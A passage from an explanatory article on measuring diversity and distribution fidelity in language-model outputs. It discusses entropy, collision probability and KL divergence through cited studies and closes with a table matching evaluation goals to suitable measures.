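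However, these measures need no corpus. Banayeeanzade and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 repeatedly gave "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city in the world. The repetition would show up as a high collision probability, without anyone having to decide how often a model should name Valparaíso. Zhang, Wang and Soh also evaluated their restored models on the 40 questions without corpus counts, using only entropy, coverage and precision.

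### When extra variety is an error

For some tasks, however, a model's answers should vary in the same way as the target's. A simulated survey should reproduce how people answer, so if 90% of people agree with a statement, a model that agrees half the time is wrong. KL divergence is useful here because, unlike entropy and the collision ratio, it depends on which answers are common.

*Speak vs. Know* (2026) measures the entropy of answers to opinion surveys as a share of the maximum possible, so 0 means the same answer every time and 1 means all answers are equally common. Human answers averaged 0.75. The models' own probabilities for the answer options were far too concentrated, averaging 0.32, while the distributions they stated were too flat, averaging 0.85. A test that rewarded entropy would rank the stated distributions above the human answers they were meant to represent. The paper also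 constructs a third distribution to balance the other two, which averaged 0.73 even though the method is not designed to produce any particular entropy.

The donation experiment by Zhang and colleagues also has human conversations as its target. One of its vocabulary measures is the proportion of three-word runs that are unique. People scored 0.892, direct prompting 0.874 and both forms of verbalized sampling 0.924. The published table marks higher values as better, but verbalized sampling overshot the human level and was further from it than direct prompting. On the similar measures for single words and word pairs, verbalized sampling remained below the human level, and its extra variety brought it closer to that level than direct prompting.

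A simulation can match the overall distribution of behavior without each simulated person behaving like the real one. For example, a model could donate the right amounts overall but assign them to the wrong people. Choosing at random among candidate replies roughly halved the mismatch in the overall distribution of donations, but the average difference within individual conversations fell only from 0.649 to 0.625.

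A prompt can also specify a distribution with little variety. For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, an even split between heads and tails has the highest possible entropy but is badly wrong. Arabi and colleagues argue that restoring diversity is therefore no substitute for matching a stated target.

*MaD-RL* (2026) trains models towards a chosen distribution, which can be equal or peaked. In its experiments, models solve maths problems in several human languages or programming problems in several programming languages. When trained on correctness alone, the models went from using the languages nearly equally to concentrating on Chinese for one set of maths problems, Spanish for another, and mostly Python for programming. Every run that also trained towards equal shares ended closer to equal than the best correctness-only run. For programming, this meant moving probability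 away from Python and C++, where the model was strongest, so a closer match to the target could reduce accuracy.

Low divergence is thus the right aim when a researcher wants to reproduce the reference, but a poor one when the reference is only convenient, as corpus counts are for someone who wants many different states.

### Matching the measure to the goal

Most goals require at least two measures, one for variety or fidelity and another for an error the first would not reveal. Every reported result should also include the model version, exact prompt, temperature and any filter on unlikely tokens.

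| Goal | Suitable measures | Also report |
|---|---|---|
| Different correct answers from repeated calls | Collision probability or effective number, with precision | Number of separate calls; which effective number |
| Reaching as many correct answers as possible | Coverage and precision | Number of replies; answers per call; source of the answer list |
| Choosing answers with equal chances | KL(Q\|\|P) or total variation from equal shares | Sample size; score of a perfect sampler; whether the draws were independent |
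| Simulating a population | Total variation or Jensen–Shannon divergence, with the collision ratio | Source and date of the human data; number of respondents; groups |
| Measuring the effect of alignment | Collision ratio and total variation against the base model | Base version; prompt given to the base model |
| Studying the influence of word frequency | KL(P\|\|Q) from corpus shares, with effective numbers for both | Corpus; name-matching rule; base of the logarithm; treatment of missing answers |
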